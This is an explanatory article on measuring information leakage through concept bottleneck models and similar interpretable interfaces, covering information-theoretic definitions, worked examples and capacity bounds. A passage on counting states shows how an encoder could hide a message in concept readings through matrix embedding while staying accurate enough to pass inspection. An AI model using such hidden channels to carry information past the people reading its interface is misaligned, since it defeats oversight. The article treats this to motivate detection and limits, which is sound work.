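# Measuring how much information leaks through an interpretable interface

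## What is an interpretable interface, and when does it leak?

An interpretable interface is a layer or message inside an AI system that people can read and that designers intend the system's decisions to pass through. Ordinary neural networks lack one, because they turn an input into an answer through thousands of numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. Some researchers therefore build networks with a readable stage in the middle. In one design, the network first fills in a list of named properties, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and then computes its answer from that list alone. In another, a language model writes out its reasoning, which is the interface, and then uses that text to produce its answer.

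Both designs depend on only the readable content getting through, but other information often does too. A number that stands for "probably a bone spur" can also vary slightly with something unrelated, and the later part of the network can detect that variation. Leakage is the information that an interface carries beyond its intended content. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions that disagree in places, but all start from this idea.

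### The concept bottleneck model

Most research on leakage concerns the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, building on an older idea from face and animal recognition of predicting concepts first and then the label. A CBM has an encoder g, which turns the input X into a list of predicted concept values Ĉ = g(X), and a head f, which turns that list into a predicted label f(Ĉ). To build one, they resized one layer of a standard image network to have exactly one neuron per concept, and added a penalty that pulls each neuron towards the true value of its concept. They tested CBMs on knee X-rays, grading osteoarthritis using ten clinical signs, and on bird photographs, classifying 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. CBMs appeal to users because they can overwrite a concept they think is wrong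 and see how the predicted label changes.

Koh and colleagues described three ways of training such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs while the head learns to predict labels from the true concept values, and the two parts meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed while the head learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

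L_Y(f(g(X)), Y) + λ · L_C(g(X), C),

where L_Y penalises wrong labels, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ falls towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network. As λ grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training.

Independent training has a practical drawback, because the head learns from clean concept values but then has to work with noisy predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) cites this mismatch as a reason to prefer sequential training as a compromise. On the birds, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 19.9% for the joint one, against 17.5% for an opaque network. Joint training therefore lowered the species error by about four points, while the concept error barely changed (3.4%, 3.4%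 and 3.1%). Slightly better concepts might explain the gain, but so might extra information in the concept layer that concept accuracy does not measure. Accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Hard, soft, logit and embedding interfaces

How much extra information an interface can carry depends on what the encoder outputs. A hard interface gives only a yes or no for each concept, a soft one gives a probability, and a logit interface gives the unbounded score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. The sigmoid is reversible, so a logit and its probability hold the same information in principle, but the choice still affects training. When Koh and colleagues connected the head of their joint bird model to probabilities instead of logits, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though user corrections worked better.

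Embedding interfaces give each concept a vector of numbers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes all of these designs in one framework. The encoder outputs k vectors of length m, one per concept, and a separate scoring function turns each vector into the probability that the user sees. With m = 1 and a scoring function that returns its input unchanged, this is the ordinary soft CBM. With a larger m, the head uses the full vector, while the user sees only the score.

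*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper, compared designs by how much more information about the label a predicted concept carries than the true concept does, averaged over concepts. The difference was 0.052 for a plain CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (CEM) and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ordering is suggestive at best. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score can also mean that the decision bypasses the interface.

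### A running example

A very small system is enough to show the problem, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. Let the concept C and a hidden bit U be two independent fair coins, and let the label simply be Y = U. The concept is then useless for predicting the label. The interface shows one number:

| C | U (= Y) | Reading Ĉ | Rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
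| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each row has probability one quarter. The rounded reading always matches the true concept. But the unrounded reading also determines the label, because the higher number of each pair occurs only when U = 1. C equals 1 at both 0.9 and 0.8, so the difference between these readings carries no information about C, although it looks like a difference in confidence about C.

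### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory puts a size on this. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is written I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. If a sensor reports a fair coin flip correctly 90% of the time, for both heads and tails, its report reduces the uncertainty about the flip from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

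Conditional mutual information asks the same thing given that a third variable is already known:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

Conditioning on the concept C excludes information about the label that the reading carries only through the concept. Suppose the label equals the concept and the interface shows the concept correctly. The reading then carries a full bit about the label, but all of it comes through the concept, so I(Ĉ;Y|C) = 0 and nothing leaks. In the running example, H(Y|C) is 1 bit because the concept does not help predict the label, and H(Y|Ĉ,C) is 0 because the reading determines the label. The difference, I(Ĉ;Y|C), is therefore 1 bit, all of it leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity as its measure of leakage. If the system in the running example rounds the reading before passing it on, the quantity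 drops to zero.

### Capacity, content and use

Three questions about an interface are easy to run together, and they can have very different answers for the same system.

One is how much information the interface could carry. The running example has four possible readings, so its interface can carry at most 2 bits. A reading with more decimal places could carry far more, and a rounded one can carry at most 1 bit.

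Another is the information the interface currently carries. Here that is 1 bit about C and 1 bit about U, which together use all 2 bits that four readings can carry. A soft interface whose encoder always output 0.9 or 0.1, depending only on C, would have the same four readings available but leak nothing.

Heads can differ in how much they use the same leaked information. Suppose three heads all receive the unrounded reading, which leaks 1 bit. The first rounds at 0.5 before doing anything else, so it predicts the label no better than a coin toss, however much the reading leaks. The second can place only one cut-off on the number and gets at most 75% right, for instance by answering 1 whenever the reading exceeds 0.15. The third can place three cut-offs and is right every time. Reliance on the leak therefore ranges from none in the first head to complete in the third.

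Real CBMs show the same separation. An independent model and a sequential model have the same encoder, trained in the same way, so their concept layers carry the same information. Only the sequential head could learn from any surplus information during training. An independent head may still give different outputs for 0.9 and 0.8 in use, but it was not trained to treat that difference as predictive of the label.

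### How researchers found the leak

An early sign of leakage appeared in the 2020 work on X-rays. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01, compared with 1 in their main model). When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, the error rose slightly, although correct values should help a model that uses its concept layer as labelled. They attributed the increase to poor alignment between the layer and the true concepts. That is a fair reading, because a head that has adapted to distorted values will do badly on correct ones whether or not the distortion was related to the label.

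In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran a more targeted test, training models on the same X-rays with a single concept in the layer. They compared each model with an oracle, a head that receives the true value of that concept. With only the tenth concept, the oracle's typical error (root mean square) on the 0-to-3 grade was 0.80. The joint model's was 0.44, nearly as good as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. They concluded that in such a model "there is no concept bottleneck".

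For the sequential and independent models they reported errors close to the oracle's (0.75 and 0.79 on the tenth concept), and they argued that training an encoder without the label does not reward it for passing on information about the label. But the sequential model matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by as much as 0.09 with standard deviations under 0.01, which leaves some room for doubt. Either a finer-grained estimate of the same clinical sign or information about other signs could explain some of that advantage.

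A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks too. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and every 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. After training the encoder, they trained a head to tell odd from even using the encoder's two probabilities. The head reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept values would give 50%.

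Their explanation is that a classifier's probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and this distance varies from image to image even when the answer is always no. For example, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. The probability for "is a 4" followed the direction along which the images vary most (a correlation of −0.72), and position along that direction is enough by itself to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. This extra information comes with the use of a continuous score, even if the encoder was never trained to send it, and the head learns to use it. Joint training also actively pushes the encoder to send such information.

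Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images, and found that leakage grew with the number of concepts. Even in yes-or-no form, a modest number of them captured more about the data than one might expect, so rounding is a weaker remedy than the running example implies. Rounding does help in simple cases. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A soft model still predicted the label well, but rounding the concepts reduced its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level.

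### Why an incomplete concept set rewards leakage

A concept set is complete when the concepts contain all the information the input has about the label, that is, when I(Y;X|C) is zero or close to it. The encoder computes its readings from the input, so the readings cannot add more about the label than the input could. I(Y;Ĉ|C) must then also be zero or close to it. If the set is incomplete, the input has information about the label that the concepts lack, and a model can use that information only by sending it through the concept layer.

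The running example shows how strongly joint training favours this. Suppose both penalties are the usual cross-entropy, measured in nats. An honest interface that shows 1 or 0 according to C has no concept loss, but the head can only guess the label, so the label loss is 0.69. The leaky readings 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average concept loss of 0.16 and allow a label loss of zero. At λ = 1 the leaky interface has a total loss of 0.16, compared with 0.69 for the honest one, and its total stays lower until λ reaches about 4. Readings of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 carry the same hidden bit with a concept loss of about 0.015, which keeps their total below the honest interface's until λ is near 46. Closer pairs of numbers would keep it lower at higher values still. Increasing the weight on the concepts makes the differences between readings smaller, but a sufficiently flexible head can still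 tell them apart.

Mahinpei and colleagues observed the effect in a slightly larger system. They generated data from three independent quantities and defined three concepts, each recording whether one quantity is positive. The label was whether at least two of them are positive. They then left out the third concept. Half the time, the two remaining concepts agree and determine the label. Otherwise the missing concept determines it, so on average the two concepts lack half a bit of information about the label. They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best attainable AUC from the two true concepts is 0.875, and a network trained on their true values scored exactly that. The joint CBM with the same two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two concept neurons alone predicted the missing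 concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding a spare, unlabelled neuron did not reliably draw the missing concept away from the labelled ones. Across training runs, the spare neuron predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. Even with the full set of three concepts, each neuron still predicted the other two concepts better than chance, with AUCs above 0.6. A complete set of concepts removes the incentive to leak information about the label, but information about one concept can still leak into another concept's neuron.

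A later paper, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), supports the link between incompleteness and leakage, naming an insufficient concept set as one of two causes of leakage.

In practice, most concept sets are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that annotating every example with many concepts is expensive, and that nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. Methods that discover concepts automatically still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that their lists have gaps too. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is worth having, and calls it "benign" when it supplies what the concepts lack while leaving each concept separately editable. In his bird experiment with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy, and a model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck reached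 73.3%. Those numbers are unexplained, but they are visibly separate from the concepts, which is more transparent than having a number labelled "wing colour" carry extra information. The gap of about 26 points shows how much accuracy a designer may have to give up for a strict bottleneck when the concept list is short.

### What the person overseeing the model sees

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show why this matters with the example of a model that examines a biopsy and makes a prediction about metastases. One version of such a model might pass only yes or no for each finding to its head, while another passes leaky probabilities. If those probabilities are rounded at 0.5, both versions can show the pathologist the same list of findings, equally accurate when she checks it against the tissue. With the hard version,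 two patients with identical findings get identical predictions, and if she disagrees, she can dispute a finding or its weight. With the leaky version, the same two patients can get different predictions, and the list doesn't explain why. The reason might be a medically relevant feature of the tissue that nobody put on the list, or it might equally be a stain used by one hospital. She can't tell which, and the accuracy of the findings may well lead her to trust the prediction more.

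Leakage can also mislead people about the world. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from movement data through a concept such as "increased tremors". Even if the predicted probability of tremor predicts the diagnosis very well, a researcher should not take that as evidence that tremor and the disease are associated. In the digit experiment, the probability of "is a 4" helped separate odd from even digits in a dataset that contained no 4s.

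## Which quantity should count as leakage?

In the running example, every reasonable definition of leakage gives the same answer, because there is one concept, the encoder reads it without error, and the only surplus in the reading is the label itself. The definitions give different answers for real interfaces, which have many concepts, misread some of them and carry several kinds of surplus. Researchers currently use three definitions. The first measures what the whole interface adds about the label once the true concepts are known. The second compares each reading with its own concept and measures the excess. The third counts everything in a reading that its concept does not account for, whether or not it relates to the label.

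### Label information beyond the concepts

Makonnen and colleagues use the conditional mutual information already worked out for the running example, now taken over all the concepts at once:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

C and Ĉ without an index stand for the full lists of true concepts and readings. The quantity can't be negative, because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average.

Leakage about the label can be at most I(Y;X|C), the label information that an incomplete concept set lacks. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls the condition I(Y;X|C) > 0 "task leakage", which is confusing because the condition only makes such leakage possible. I(Y;X|C) depends on the data and the list of concepts, so it is the same for every model trained on them. In the running example, it is 1 bit for the leaky interface and stays 1 bit after rounding removes the leak.

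Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing one quantity by the other, as a possible refinement:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) / I(Y;X|C).

The ratio is the share of the missing label information that gets through the interface. It is 1 in the running example and 0 after rounding. However, it does not reflect how much information was missing. If a concept set lacks only 0.01 bits about the label and all of it leaks, the ratio is still 1, although the leak is a hundredth of that in the running example. For a complete concept set, the ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Reports that give the ratio should therefore also give the ceiling.

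### Scores for single concepts

A single figure for the whole interface does not show which reading leaks. Parisini and colleagues work at the level of individual concepts, with a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and an interconcept leakage score (ICL). For the reading of concept i, they can be written as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y)),

ICL_ij = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;C_j) − I(C_i;C_j)] / H(C_j)).

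CTL measures how much more information the reading carries about the label than the true concept does. ICL measures the same difference for another concept, j. Both subtract the true concept's information because true concepts are related to the label and to each other. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a perfect reading of wing colour carries some information about tail colour, and only information beyond that amount suggests leakage.

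Dividing by an entropy puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score can look small for reasons unrelated to the leak. With 200 equally common bird species, H(Y) is about 7.6 bits, so a reading that leaks one bit about the species has a CTL of only 0.13. If it is the only leaky reading among 112, the average CTL is about 0.001. The highest possible score is also often below 1. If a true concept already supplies 40% of the label information, its reading can score at most 0.6. CTL values from different tasks, or from different concepts in one task, are therefore hard to compare without the values in bits.

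When a reading carries less information about the label than its concept does, the difference between them is negative. This means that the encoder has learned the concept badly. Leakage can't be negative, so the measure truncates the difference at zero. Truncating before averaging prevents a poor reading of one concept from canceling a leak through another. A poor reading can still cancel a leak through the same reading, as the next part shows.

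Anyone copying these definitions from the later literature should check one formula. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same two comparisons without the normalisation, but in a text version of the June 2026 preprint the condition for interconcept leakage appears as

I(Ĉ_i;C_i) > I(C_i;C_i).

This inequality cannot hold. The mutual information of a variable with itself is its entropy, so the right-hand side is H(C_i), and no reading can carry more information about a concept than its entropy. The second variable on each side was almost certainly meant to be another concept, C_j, which gives I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j). A figure caption in the same paper refers to "another concept", and the accompanying conference slides, *Position* (2026), define leakage as unnecessary information about other concepts or the task. The error may have arisen when the paper was converted to text, so it is worth checking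 the published version.

### How a badly learned concept hides leakage

CTL subtracts one mutual information from another, while Makonnen and colleagues condition on the true concepts. The two operations sound alike, and a short derivation shows how they differ. Consider the information that the readings and the true concepts together carry about the label, I(Y;Ĉ,C). The chain rule of information theory allows it to be split in either order:

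I(Y;Ĉ,C) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Ĉ|C),

I(Y;Ĉ,C) = I(Y;Ĉ) + I(Y;C|Ĉ).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

I(Y;Ĉ) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) − I(Y;C|Ĉ).

The left side is the kind of difference that CTL uses. On the right, I(Y;Ĉ|C) is the leakage, and I(Y;C|Ĉ) is the label information in the true concepts that is missing from the readings. A difference score is therefore leakage minus this loss. The identity also holds for a single reading and its concept, and for ICL with C_j in place of Y.

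Suppose the concept C and a hidden bit U are independent fair coins, and the label is the pair (C, U), so that there are four classes. The reading takes four values. Rounded at 0.5, it gives C correctly 90% of the time, and its exact value within each half also gives U correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each 90% guess is worth 0.53 bits. Then:

- I(Y;Ĉ) is 1.06 bits, from two guesses at 0.53 bits each.
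- I(Y;C) is 1 bit.
- I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 0.53 bits, all of it about U.
- I(Y;C|Ĉ) is 0.47 bits, the part of C that the reading misses.

The reading leaks more than half a bit, but the difference is only 0.06 bits. Dividing by H(Y), which is 2 bits, gives a CTL of 0.03. CTL therefore misses nearly the whole leak at a concept accuracy of 90%, which would be respectable in many applications. If both guesses are right only 80% of the time, the reading still leaks 0.28 bits, but the difference is negative, so CTL is truncated to zero. This also affects comparisons between models, because improving the encoder's accuracy on the concept can raise CTL even if the hidden information stays the same.

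Conditioning also has a weakness, which favours the difference score. Let C and U be independent fair bits, let the label be C XOR U, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match, and let the reading show U but nothing about C. Someone who knows the true concept can combine it with the reading to work out the label, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 1 bit. But the head receives only the reading, so it can do no better than guess, and the difference score is correctly zero. I(Y;Ĉ|C) can therefore include information that is useful only with a concept value the interface has failed to pass on. This effect is small when the interface reads its concepts well, because the head then has nearly everything that the true concepts would supply.

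### Everything the concept does not account for

The measures so far concern the label or another concept on the list. A reading could also vary with the camera, the lighting or the patient's sex, and score zero on all of them if these have no connection with the label or the other concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to any such surplus. Ordinary training, they point out, rewards a reading for containing all of its concept and never for containing only its concept. A reading that encoded the entire input would still meet the requirement. Their alternative is to make

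I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j)

as small as possible, and they use it as a training penalty. It measures what the reading still reveals about the input once its own concept is known. It is zero exactly when the input affects the reading only through that concept. Two images with the same true value of the concept then have to produce the same reading, apart from random noise that has nothing to do with either image.

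They call the unlisted properties of an input nuisances, and separate those that help determine the label from those that don't. Training on the label encourages a network to keep the useful ones, but the others often survive too. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images, the label was an object's shape, and the scene's orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the label. The readings of a standard CBM removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation that remained in the comparison, against 43% for an ordinary network. In a second dataset, MPI3D, the corresponding figures for an object's vertical position were 7% and 11%. These are estimates from trained classifiers, so the exact values are uncertain, but they give good reason to think that irrelevant surplus exists in practice.

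For these tests, Almudévar and colleagues measured I(N_j;Ĉ|C), where N_j is one named nuisance, and divided it by the nuisance's entropy H(N_j). This measure is narrower than their training penalty because it covers only labelled nuisances and conditions on all the concepts together. It therefore doesn't count information about concept 2 in the reading of concept 1, and a low ratio doesn't show that I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) is small.

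The broader quantity is awkward to use because it can be infinite. A real number has unlimited decimal places, and a noise-free encoder can in principle fill them with details of the input. Almudévar and colleagues add random noise to the encoder's output to make the mathematics tractable. The noise also keeps the quantity finite, but its size then depends partly on how much noise the designer chooses.

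The more serious problem is that I(Ĉ;X|C) can count uncertainty as leakage even when the encoder reports it accurately. Suppose half the images are clear and half are so blurred that the concept is equally likely to be present or absent. An accurate encoder outputs 1 or 0 for the clear images and 0.5 for the blurred ones. Someone who already knows the true concept still learns from the output whether the image was blurred, so I(Ĉ;X|C) is 1 bit. Most people would call this output well calibrated rather than leaky.

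No choice of reading avoids this. For the surplus to be zero, blurred images must produce the same distribution of readings as images with the concept, and also the same distribution as images without it, because a blurred image may belong to either group. The two groups must then have identical distributions, so the readings carry no information about the concept. A reading can be informative with zero surplus only if the input determines whether the concept is present. That assumption is reasonable for computer-generated shapes, whose properties the software sets, but much less so for a faint shadow on an X-ray.

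### Two cases where the definitions disagree

The two systems below are invented for illustration. Each has two concepts, c1 and c2, which are independent fair coin flips, with readings ĉ1 and ĉ2.

**Case A.** The label is y = c1 OR c2, so it is 1 unless both concepts are 0. The reading ĉ2 shows only c2, while ĉ1 shows both c1 and the label. For example, ĉ1 could be 0.9 when c1 = 1, 0.3 when c1 = 0 and y = 1, and 0.1 when c1 = 0 and y = 0. Rounding ĉ1 at 0.5 always recovers c1.

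The true concepts determine the label, so H(Y|C) is zero. The readings cannot reduce it further, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is also zero. However, the CTL for ĉ1 is about 0.62, the highest score ĉ1 could have. The label is 1 three times out of four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing c1 removes 0.31 bits, since c1 = 1 determines the label and c1 = 0 leaves both labels equally likely. Knowing ĉ1 removes all 0.81 bits. The difference is 0.5 bits, and dividing it by 0.81 gives the CTL of about 0.62.

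That excess is information about c2. When c1 = 0, the label equals c2, so ĉ1 reveals c2. When c1 = 1, ĉ1 carries no information about c2. The average is half a bit, which gives an ICL of 0.5 for ĉ1 with respect to c2. I(Ĉ_1;X|C_1) is also 0.5 bits, since this information about c2 is the only part of ĉ1 that c1 does not determine.

I(Y;Ĉ|C) is correctly zero here, because a complete and accurate list of concepts would predict the label just as well. But the system may still mislead its user. A head can get every label right by checking whether ĉ1 exceeds 0.2 and ignoring ĉ2. If a user then corrects c2 from 0 to 1 when c1 = 0, the label should change to 1 but won't. Milder versions of this failure are likely in practice, since Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage between concepts even with a complete set.

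In **Case B**, the label is instead a hidden fair bit u, unrelated to both concepts. The encoder computes another fair bit r, independent of everything else, from an irrelevant detail of the input. The reading ĉ1 shows c1 and encodes r in its decimals. The reading ĉ2 shows c2 and encodes r XOR u in its decimals.

Neither reading alone helps predict the label, because r is independent of u, and r XOR u is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever u is. Neither reading gives any information about the other concept either, so CTL and ICL are both zero throughout. But someone who sees both readings can recover the label by comparing the two hidden bits, which differ when the label is 1 and match when it is 0, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 1 bit. Each reading also carries one bit that its own concept does not explain, so I(Ĉ_1;X|C_1) and I(Ĉ_2;X|C_2) are both 1 bit.

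Training is unlikely to produce such a neat code by accident. A milder form is more plausible, in which each reading holds a weak clue and the readings together hold a much stronger one. Scores computed from one reading at a time can understate such a leak even when they detect it.

The table adds the earlier examples. Where two values appear, they belong to ĉ1 and ĉ2 in that order.

| System | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | CTL | ICL | I(Ĉ_j;X\|C_j) |
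|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 bit | 1 | one concept only | 1 bit |
| Concept and hidden bit each read with 90% accuracy | 0.53 bits | 0.03 | one concept only | 1.47 bits |
| Honest uncertainty about blurred images, with Y = C | 0 | 0 | one concept only | 1 bit |
| Case A | 0 | 0.62, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 bits, 0 |
| Case B | 1 bit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 bit, 1 bit |

The figure of 1.47 bits in the second row is based on the assumption that features of the input cause the encoder's errors. Under that assumption, the errors also count as surplus, because they reveal something about the input that the true concept doesn't. This is another reason to be careful about equating I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) with hidden messages.

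### Choosing a quantity

A designer who wants to know whether the stated concepts can account for the model's accuracy should use I(Y;Ĉ|C). It covers all the readings together, so it includes the combination in Case B, and errors in reading the concepts don't reduce it. However, it doesn't show where the leak is, and once the set of concepts is complete, it is zero even if information leaks between them.

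CTL is a more local measure. It shows whether a particular reading predicts the label better than its name would justify, so it is useful for finding the readings to inspect first. A high value is a warning because, by the identity, leakage is at least as large as the difference in bits. A low value is only weak evidence that leakage is low, unless the encoder also reads the concept accurately and someone has checked the readings in combination.

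ICL is relevant to whether users can correct one concept without its old value surviving in another reading. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats information about other concepts as always undesirable, but says that information about the label that the concepts lack may be "both a curse" and "a blessing", since it makes the model less interpretable but more expressive. Espinosa Zarlenga also defends some leakage because incomplete concept sets need it. If they are right, I(Y;Ĉ|C) measures the kind of leakage whose harm is disputed, and is zero in Case A, where the leakage is the kind that *Foundations of Interpretable Models* rejects outright. Reporting ICL as well would cover Case A, but not a version of Case B in which the hidden bit was a third concept, because ICL compares only one reading with one concept at a time.

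I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) is the right quantity for a guarantee against any surplus, including a sensitive attribute that has no bearing on today's label but might matter to someone who reuses the readings. Provided that the readings share no random noise, the values for the individual concepts add up to a limit on label leakage:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ Σ_j I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j).

The readings can't contain more information about the label than about the input, and their joint surplus about the input can't exceed the sum of their separate surpluses. In Case B the two sides are 1 bit and 2 bits. If every term on the right is zero, CTL and ICL are also zero, so this is the strictest of the definitions. The condition about noise matters because, if r in Case B came from a random number generator instead of the input, each reading alone would contain only its concept and noise. Both terms on the right would then be zero, but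 the pair would still reveal u.

All these quantities treat the recorded value of C as the intended content. Suppose doctors record a bone spur only as present or absent, and the reading rises with the size of the spur. If size helps to predict the severity of the disease, every definition that refers to the label can count this as leakage, even though a radiologist might think the reading means exactly what it should. Recording the spur's size instead would make the apparent leak disappear without any change to the model, so the meaning of a leakage figure depends on what each concept was supposed to include.

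## How much could the interface carry at most?

To use any of the definitions above, a designer needs data labelled with the true concepts and a way to estimate information from it. A designer can find an upper limit on leakage without either, by counting the interface's possible readings. If there are only eight, no encoder can send more than 3 bits through the interface, whatever those bits are about.

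### Capacity as a ceiling

Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a channel in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It is the largest possible mutual information between what goes into the channel and what comes out, over all the ways of choosing the inputs. In an interface, the encoder sends a signal S and the head receives the reading Ĉ. With K for the capacity,

K = max I(S;Ĉ), over all distributions of S.

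If there is no noise and the reading can take n values, then K = log₂ n. An encoder reaches this limit by using all n values equally often.

The encoder computes its signal from the input, so the reading can't contain more information about the input than about the signal, and I(X;Ĉ) ≤ K. Some of that information is intended. The chain rule separates it from the rest:

I(X;Ĉ) = I(C;Ĉ) + I(X;Ĉ|C).

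The reading also can't reveal more about the label than about the input, so

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(X;Ĉ|C) ≤ K − I(C;Ĉ).

Leakage cannot exceed the capacity that the intended content leaves free, which is 1 of the 2 bits in the running example. This limit holds however the encoder arranges its signals, so it also covers codes that nobody has thought to look for. But it is often far above the actual leakage.

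### Counting states

The bird dataset has 112 yes-or-no attributes. A hard interface that shows all of them has 2¹¹² possible readings, so its capacity is 112 bits. Naming one of 200 equally common species takes only log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits. Eight attributes would be enough to give each species its own code, so a hard interface can still carry the whole answer.

An encoder could hide a message in the attributes while reporting nearly all of them correctly. Suppose it numbers fifteen of the attributes from 1 to 15 in binary, and the head combines the numbers of those marked "yes" with XOR, digit by digit. The result is a number from 0 to 15. Flipping attribute k XORs the result with k, so the encoder can produce any result it wants by flipping at most one of the fifteen. A second group of fifteen gives another four bits. Together the two groups can carry any of 256 values with at most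 two of the 112 attributes wrong. That is an error of at most 1.8%, while the bird models of Koh and colleagues had concept errors of more than 3%. People use this method, called matrix embedding, to hide messages in image files. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a code, but the example shows that a model with high concept accuracy can still carry a large hidden message. If the true attributes already identify the species, a hidden copy of the species adds no information about the label, but the same code could carry something unrelated, such as who took the photograph.

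Soft interfaces can carry far more information. A noiseless real number has unlimited capacity, but computers usually store such numbers in 32 bits, so 112 of them can carry at most 3,584 bits. Rounding each probability to two decimals before the head receives it leaves 101 possible values per concept, or about 746 bits in total. Rounding only the displayed numbers doesn't reduce the capacity, because the head still receives the unrounded ones.

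The count has to include everything the head receives. Parisini and colleagues trained concept embedding models (CEMs) with 16 numbers for each score the user sees, so with 112 concepts the head receives 1,792 numbers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which CEMs kept essentially the same accuracy on the birds after losing up to 90% of their concepts. Some models also have a bypass, which gives the head unlabelled features of the input directly, alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a bypass as one more concept representation through which information can leak, and its capacity belongs in the total.

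Capacity alone does not predict how much a trained model will leak. A logit and its probability have the same capacity before rounding. Yet when Parisini and colleagues raised the weight on the concepts, the lowest leakage was higher for logit models than for soft models, and neither reached zero.

### Limits from noise

Noise makes the capacity of a real number finite. If random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution is added to each number, its capacity is

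½ · log₂(1 + SNR) bits,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared size of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. A ratio of 9 gives 1.66 bits.

The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues is trained to push each reading towards +3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent, with noise of variance 1. At this signal-to-noise ratio of 9, each reading can carry at most 1.66 bits. If a concept is present in half the images, a reading that conveys only that concept uses about 0.99 bits, which leaves about two-thirds of a bit for other information. Across 112 concepts the total capacity is 186 bits, more than that of a hard interface, so the noise alone does not make this a narrow channel.

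The formula also holds only if something enforces a limit on the size of the signal. An encoder that can send +30 and −30 through the same noise has a signal-to-noise ratio of 900 and a capacity of 4.9 bits per number. Clipping every signal to the range from −3 to +3 enforces a limit, whereas a training penalty only discourages large signals. The noise must also remain when the model is in use. If the designer removes it after training, the capacity is again that of a noiseless number.

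### The chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, and the same number of bits can be worth very different amounts to someone who has one chance to guess. Geoffrey Smith, who studied how computer programs leak secrets, proposed a measure for this situation in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). Min-entropy leakage compares the chance of guessing a hidden value U in one attempt before and after seeing the reading:

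log₂ [ Σ_ĉ max_u p(u,ĉ) / max_u p(u) ].

The denominator is the chance of guessing correctly by always choosing the most common value. The numerator is the chance of guessing correctly by choosing the most likely value after seeing the reading. It is a sum with one term for each possible reading, and no term can exceed the denominator. A deterministic interface with n possible readings can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most n.

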